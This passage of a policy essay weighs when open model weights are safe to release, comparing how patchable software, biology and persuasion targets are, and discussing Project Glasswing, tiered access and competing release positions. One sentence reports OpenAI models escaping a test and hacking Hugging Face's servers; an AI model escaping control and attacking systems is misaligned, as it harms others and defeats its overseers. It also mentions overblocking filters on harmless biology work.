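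However, many defenders will not have the better model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefits go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems, and that another country's government can cut off access. The Trump administration did this in June 2026, when it shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. It later let the company restore access for a limited group of approved organisations. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) adds that high costs and changing access restrictions together make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use such models consistently. Even developers who want to help defenders may have to exclude the weakest of them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access than attackers, predicts that more capable models will usually require more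 mature organisations to handle them safely.

The experts in the Axios article think companies can defend themselves without the most advanced models. This is probably true for a company that needs to install updates and separate its networks, but less likely for one that has to find unknown flaws in its own code before an attacker does.

Even with access, a better model protects a target only if it can produce a fix and the fix can spread.

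| Target | Can a better model produce a fix? | Does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and cloud services | Usually | Yes, mostly automatically |
| Software that owners update themselves | Usually | Slowly and unevenly |
| Fraud filters | Often, until fraudsters adapt | Quickly within each bank |
| DNA screening | Often | Quickly among suppliers that screen |
| The human body | Sometimes, after long trials | Mostly person by person |
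| Human judgement | Rarely, though it can filter messages | Where an institution controls the channel |
| Physical infrastructure | For control software, but not for steel | Over years |

The argument works well for the first row and for some filters. It is weakest in biology, because design takes up only a small part of the time needed to develop a vaccine, which is Toner's own example.

A better model can sometimes help people who have already been fooled. At one bank in Project Glasswing, an attacker broke into a customer's email account, made fake phone calls and tried to send a $1.5 million wire transfer. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. The model improved a check that the bank already controlled, but it didn't make anyone harder to fool.

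### Inventing a fix and getting people to use it

Patchability may also change over time. How patchable a target seems depends on how long people now take to fix it. AI can already repair some code and may soon help design vaccines. If AI can do in days what used to take years, a target that is unpatchable today may be patchable in a few years.

Targets that are hard to patch now could become easier to patch. But people have to invent a fix and then adopt it, and so far AI has helped much more with invention than with adoption.

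In *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, Kumari cites a study of flaws in software components that companies had taken from elsewhere. Half of these flaws were gone after 358 days. In the decay model, that gives a k of about 0.06 a month, roughly an eighth of the rate in the quick case. Suppose a maintainer needs two weeks to write a fix, and it then takes 358 days for half of the users to install it. If AI writes the fix in one day, the time until half of the users are safe falls from 372 days to 359. If AI instead halves the time users take to install the fix, it falls to 193 days.

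Adoption takes so long partly because every user has to repeat the work. Kumari also describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in a component that 285,000 business applications might contain. If each owner fixed the problem separately, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or about 20 hours and $2,500 per application. Both companies sell help with this kind of work, so they have an interest in a high figure. AI could make the most difference by taking over this repeated work. If it could find the affected applications, upgrade them and test the results, it might cut the time per application from 20 hours to two.

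AI can't do much to help defend systems whose owners haven't decided to act. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Both measures already exist, but many of these businesses assume that nobody will bother to attack them. That was often true because skilled attackers were scarce, but AI is making the assumption unsafe.

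Bernardi and colleagues give smoking as a precedent, since society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. They think known fixes go unused because too few people understand them, because organisations lack money or technical skill, or because nobody coordinates the work between countries. A better model may reduce the shortage of skill, but it does less about the other problems.

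Institutions have begun to change in response to AI. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, rose from about nine a month to about 70 by August. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs, and industry groups have announced at least five projects with similar aims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. It is too early to know whether these efforts will work. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find and disclose flaws will probably fail if they ignore projects' capacity to respond.

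For serious flaws it reports to software makers from January 2027 onward, Anthropic will also wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing them. It said the old deadline assumed that repairs moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that neither is true any longer. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports an exception for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, where Anthropic will agree a timetable with the supplier. The company evidently expects AI to speed up some repairs much more than others.

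AI could change patchability most by moving the decision to adopt a defence from many people to a few. Formal verification could do this for some shared code, since one proof protects everyone who installs the code. Phone makers may be able to do something similar for telephone scams by adding a model, delivered through ordinary updates, that recognises a likely scam and warns the owner during the call. The model would make mistakes, scammers would learn to get around it, and some people wouldn't want a machine listening to their calls. But people called by a scammer posing as a son who needs money would have some protection at home, where they now have very little.

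### Targets, routes and institutions

The distinction between targets that people can repair quickly and targets that they can't still holds, but these objections show that nobody can tell which kind a target is from the target alone.

A released model can have much more offensive value against one water company than another, even if both own identical controllers. The more vulnerable company has connected its controllers to the internet so that its only technician can check them from home. The other keeps them off the internet and has engineers who install updates at the next planned shutdown.

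Whether a target can be patched therefore depends on the target, the routes to it, and the institutions that defend it. Judging this requires knowing which routes an attacker could realistically take, whether most of them pass through a checkpoint, who controls that checkpoint, how quickly they can change it, and whether they can keep it working. The answer may change as released models or institutions improve.

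Under this definition, human judgement is harder to patch in some settings than in others. An accountant whose company calls back to confirm every large payment before making it is better protected against scams than a woman at home, whose bank can hold a transfer but can't stop her from handing cash to someone at her door.

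## What the distinction implies for decisions about release

A developer that is about to publish a model's weights can't find out how every bank and water company defends itself. It can ask who would be able to do something useful with a few months' warning. The answer differs so much between software, biology and persuasion that it supports an argument for treating them differently:

1. Publishing a model's weights is permanent.
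2. Where defenders can harden their targets, a delay lets them do so before attackers have the model.
3. Where they can't, a delay only postpones the harm, unless people use the time to build other defences.

If this is right, developers should hold back a model that is good at hacking until defenders have made the important fixes. They shouldn't expect a similar delay to make a model that is good at virology safe to publish.

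### What a developer gains by waiting

The first premise is true of the weights. That gives developers who are unsure about a model a good reason to wait, since they can still release it next year. But a capability doesn't stay rare just because its first developer withholds it.

Toner distinguishes limits on the frontier (whatever the best models can do at the time) from limits on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that reach it, whereas a fixed capability gets cheaper. If matching a certain hacking skill costs $100 million at first and the cost falls by two-thirds a year, it will cost about $3.7 million after three years and about $137,000 after six.

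Toner expects a permanent limit on a fixed AI capability to become more intrusive and less effective over time, and compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on chip exports can still restrict who builds the largest data centres, but they won't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

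The value of waiting also depends on other developers. If a rival has already published a model that is just as good at hacking, a developer that withholds its own prevents little harm. The most important decision is therefore whether to publish the first open model at a dangerous level, and the company making that decision may not be the most careful one.

### A head start for defenders

Toner says the adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when almost anyone can get it. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, and make it start earlier by testing models well enough to predict what the next ones will do. Toner wants governments and companies to use the time for defences, many of which don't involve AI, such as advising utilities on security or stockpiling protective equipment.

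Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use a buffer deliberately. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could repair important software before similar models spread. By June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models this strong within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

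Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Open-source maintainers have fixed a small share of the flaws reported to them, but companies that control their own code can fix flaws quickly. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that such companies may have needed only a few weeks.

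The second premise therefore holds for organisations that have the model and the staff to act on it, but most had neither. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, to the 50 or so already in its programme. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

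Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. Access to Mythos Preview might do little for a small hospital with no one to interpret what it finds. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit a hospital's or water company's actual systems, and send engineers to install them. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon also want more help for defenders abroad, since the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms.

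Restricting access also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that it delays useful products and makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check. It can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safety filters on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

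More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that some defenders need them, although better exceptions for defenders might also have solved the problem.

Anthropic has since tried to provide such exceptions. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest, which covers tasks such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within days. The next level adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test. The highest is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review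 applicants.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each. For users without special access, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With special access, the model succeeded in four attempts at the lowest level and 34 at the middle level. A developer that keeps its model closed can therefore give different users very different offensive abilities, at least when they don't try to deceive the filters.

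Defenders also need a new head start with each generation of models. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Help Net Security that every round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery.

### Why early access does less for biology and persuasion

Mythos Preview gave Mozilla a list of flaws in code that Mozilla owned. If a biology model found a weakness in human immunity, there would be no maintainer to send the report to, and the report itself could be dangerous.

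In biology, the nearest equivalent to a software vendor is a company that writes software for screening DNA orders. Early access to a new design model could help it update its tools before the model becomes public, much as developers patched those tools in 2025. Vaccine makers could use early access too, but it would probably save them little time because design is the quick part of their work.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that capable models could soon help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a question to test before release, not yet as a finding. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments can't wait for the dangerous model before starting on vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring. If a defence takes five years to build and open models trail closed ones by seven months, work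 has to start almost four and a half years before the dangerous closed model appears.

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Since then, the United States has tightened its rules on DNA screening but, like other rich countries, has also cut funding for international health. People have used this buffer much less energetically than software companies used theirs.

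Ee and Kraprayoon give China's COVID-19 policy as an example of a wasted delay. China kept the virus largely under control within its borders for two years after the first outbreak. But its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few of its older people took them, so a great many people died when the restrictions ended. The delay still gave people two more years of fairly normal life, so "only postpones" in the third premise is slightly too harsh.

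Defenders can do even less with a delay when the threat is persuasion. Researchers could use early access to measure how persuasive a model is, and platforms could prepare to detect its output. But nobody can patch voters' susceptibility to manipulation, and lessons about it can fade within two months, so a warning given at the start of a six-month delay might wear off before the model is released. Scams are a partial exception, because a bank could use those six months to introduce a hold on payments to new recipients.

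### Keeping capabilities from spreading, or preparing for them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes letting a technology spread freely if it favours defenders and restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The paper would restrict AI for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure, because many viruses have no cure and the software in power and water systems may go unpatched for years or decades. It gives Chrome, which updates often, as an example of software that is easier to defend. Its position therefore already depends on something close to whether defenders can patch the target.

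They would track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, guard the weights of dangerous models against terrorists, and check the identity of customers who want risky capabilities. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban would apply to one field and leave most open models unaffected.

Toner reads the non-proliferation proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues as a plan to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues do write that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, but they don't say when the restrictions would end. If the capability keeps getting cheaper, governments would have to keep tightening the controls to get the same protection. Toner also supports short delays, and finds that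 many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about how to divide effort between restriction and defences.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of restriction. They most distrust government measures that act on harm that hasn't happened, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They accept some modest steps, such as voluntary testing that gives defenders more time. But they expect that a serious attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would lead to licences for models and limits on what researchers may publish, and then to similar restrictions on the next technology.

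Events in June 2026 give this fear some support. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount that the White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models before release, then banned access to Mythos worldwide less than two weeks later. One senior official had wanted a system like the one for approving new drugs. But emergency powers don't always last. The government lifted the ban by the end of the month, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe how courts and officials eventually rolled back American restrictions on encryption.

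Kapoor and Narayanan favor making society more resilient. Their best evidence is that automated tools for finding software flaws, which work far faster than any person, have been free to download for years and became mainly defensive because developers ran them on their own code. This is a fair precedent for models that find flaws, but a weaker one for models that also write the attack, and it has little bearing on diseases. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on checkpoints such as screening DNA orders, which many suppliers still don't do.

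They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and companies to work together, something the US government has been bad at. A restriction needs far fewer people to act, which makes it tempting but also means that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a different case against early restrictions. It argues that voters and politicians hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens. AI will probably make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first victims will be few and governments will then clamp down. On this view, people worried about AI shouldn't use their political influence to push for a ban they wouldn't get.

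The prediction about politics is plausible, but a ban passed after the first attack can't recall the model used in it. That may be tolerable for hacking, because system owners can fix many of the flaws the model exploits. A model that helps with biological attacks would stay useful to the next attacker, and the ban would only stop the release of stronger models.

The essay also concedes that attacks with biological weapons are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small disaster before a large one. If somebody attempts such an attack every five years on average, and open models take two years to go from doubling its deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand, there is a 67% chance that nobody attempts one in those two years. The essay replies that better AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone may be enough to alarm governments.

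### Expected deaths and the benefits of openness

Some people accept that publishing a model with strong biological skills would probably kill many people, but still wouldn't campaign against it. A calculation illustrates their reasoning. COVID-19 killed perhaps 30 million people. If a public model that helps amateurs make biological weapons raised the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by a third of a percentage point, it would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, those deaths would amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, probably more than the extra economic benefit of publishing the weights.

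Nobody has measured that third of a percentage point. It depends mostly on how many reasonably competent people would try, and it could easily be ten times too high or too low. The estimate also assumes that equally capable closed models have working safeguards, since otherwise attackers would get the help anyway, and that biological defences stay roughly as they are. If screening and other measures stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the figure would fall to 20,000.

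The argument for accepting such a loss of life is that open weights might reduce the larger danger of people losing control of much more powerful AI systems. Outside researchers can study and retrain an open model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow, and the public can see what AI can do. If this lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation, which equals the deaths the model would cause in 80 years.

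That tenth of a point is even more speculative than the pandemic estimate. Outside safety researchers have mostly worked with fairly small models, so publishing the largest may add little to their work. Closed developers could also give researchers deeper access without publishing anything. People persuaded by the argument should still want developers to remove virology from the training data and governments to improve DNA screening, because both would save lives while keeping most of the benefit.

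### What each position assumes about patchability

| Position | What has to be true of the targets | Where this is most doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading | They stay hard to protect for as long as the restrictions hold | Browsers and other software that updates quickly |
| Toner: delay briefly and prepare | Defences can be ready when the buffer ends | Vaccines, buildings and political persuasion |
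| Kapoor and Narayanan: build resilience | Most serious attacks pass through something people can harden, and somebody will pay to harden it | New diseases, and small organisations with no money |
| *Open Questions On Open Weights*: wait for a small disaster | Defenders can catch up after the first attack | A disease that spreads before anyone reacts |
| The companies' letter: keep open models available | Defenders can turn the same model into fixes about as fast as attackers turn it into attacks | Any target without a fix |

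None of these positions is right about every target. The companies' letter is most convincing about attacks on browsers and least convincing about new biological viruses, and a ban on open virology models is reasonable even if a ban on open coding models is not. Much of the public debate is about whether open weights are good or bad in general, which makes it hard to argue for treating the two cases differently.

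### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to everyone. Above certain thresholds, only approved researchers could download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank share data only with trusted users. Other researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without getting a copy. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

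They also want specialists in each field to help set the thresholds, because even experts in the same field may be looking at different dangers. For example, the US National Academies studied AI tools that design proteins, while RAND studied general-purpose language models and was considerably more alarmed.

Closed developers already divide access by field. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology with blocks on cybersecurity and biology, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases 'safe' version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work, but kept those on virology and toxicology. Security teams and life scientists now apply for fuller access through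 separate programmes.

Skills are harder to release separately when a developer publishes a model's weights. A model that is good at coding, persuasion and virology is a single file with a single release date, so the developer has to base that date on the target that is hardest to protect, unless it can remove the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of the model's hacking skill remained, and further training may restore some of what a developer removes. Letting approved researchers download the weights carries a different risk, that one of them leaks a copy. If 1,000 groups have a copy and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking it, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak within a year.

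Any system of tiers also needs tests before release. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks China might take part because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its sales. But Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner has also proposed testing the most advanced models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that testers of open models should assume users will remove the safeguards.

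With such tests, a developer could set a different release condition for each field. It might publish a model with strong hacking skills once the makers of the main browsers and operating systems have used it and shipped fixes. It might leave expert virology out of every open model until DNA screening covers nearly all suppliers and countries have general defences, which could take many years. Delaying release would probably prevent little harm from political persuasion, since people can already make a small open model highly persuasive.
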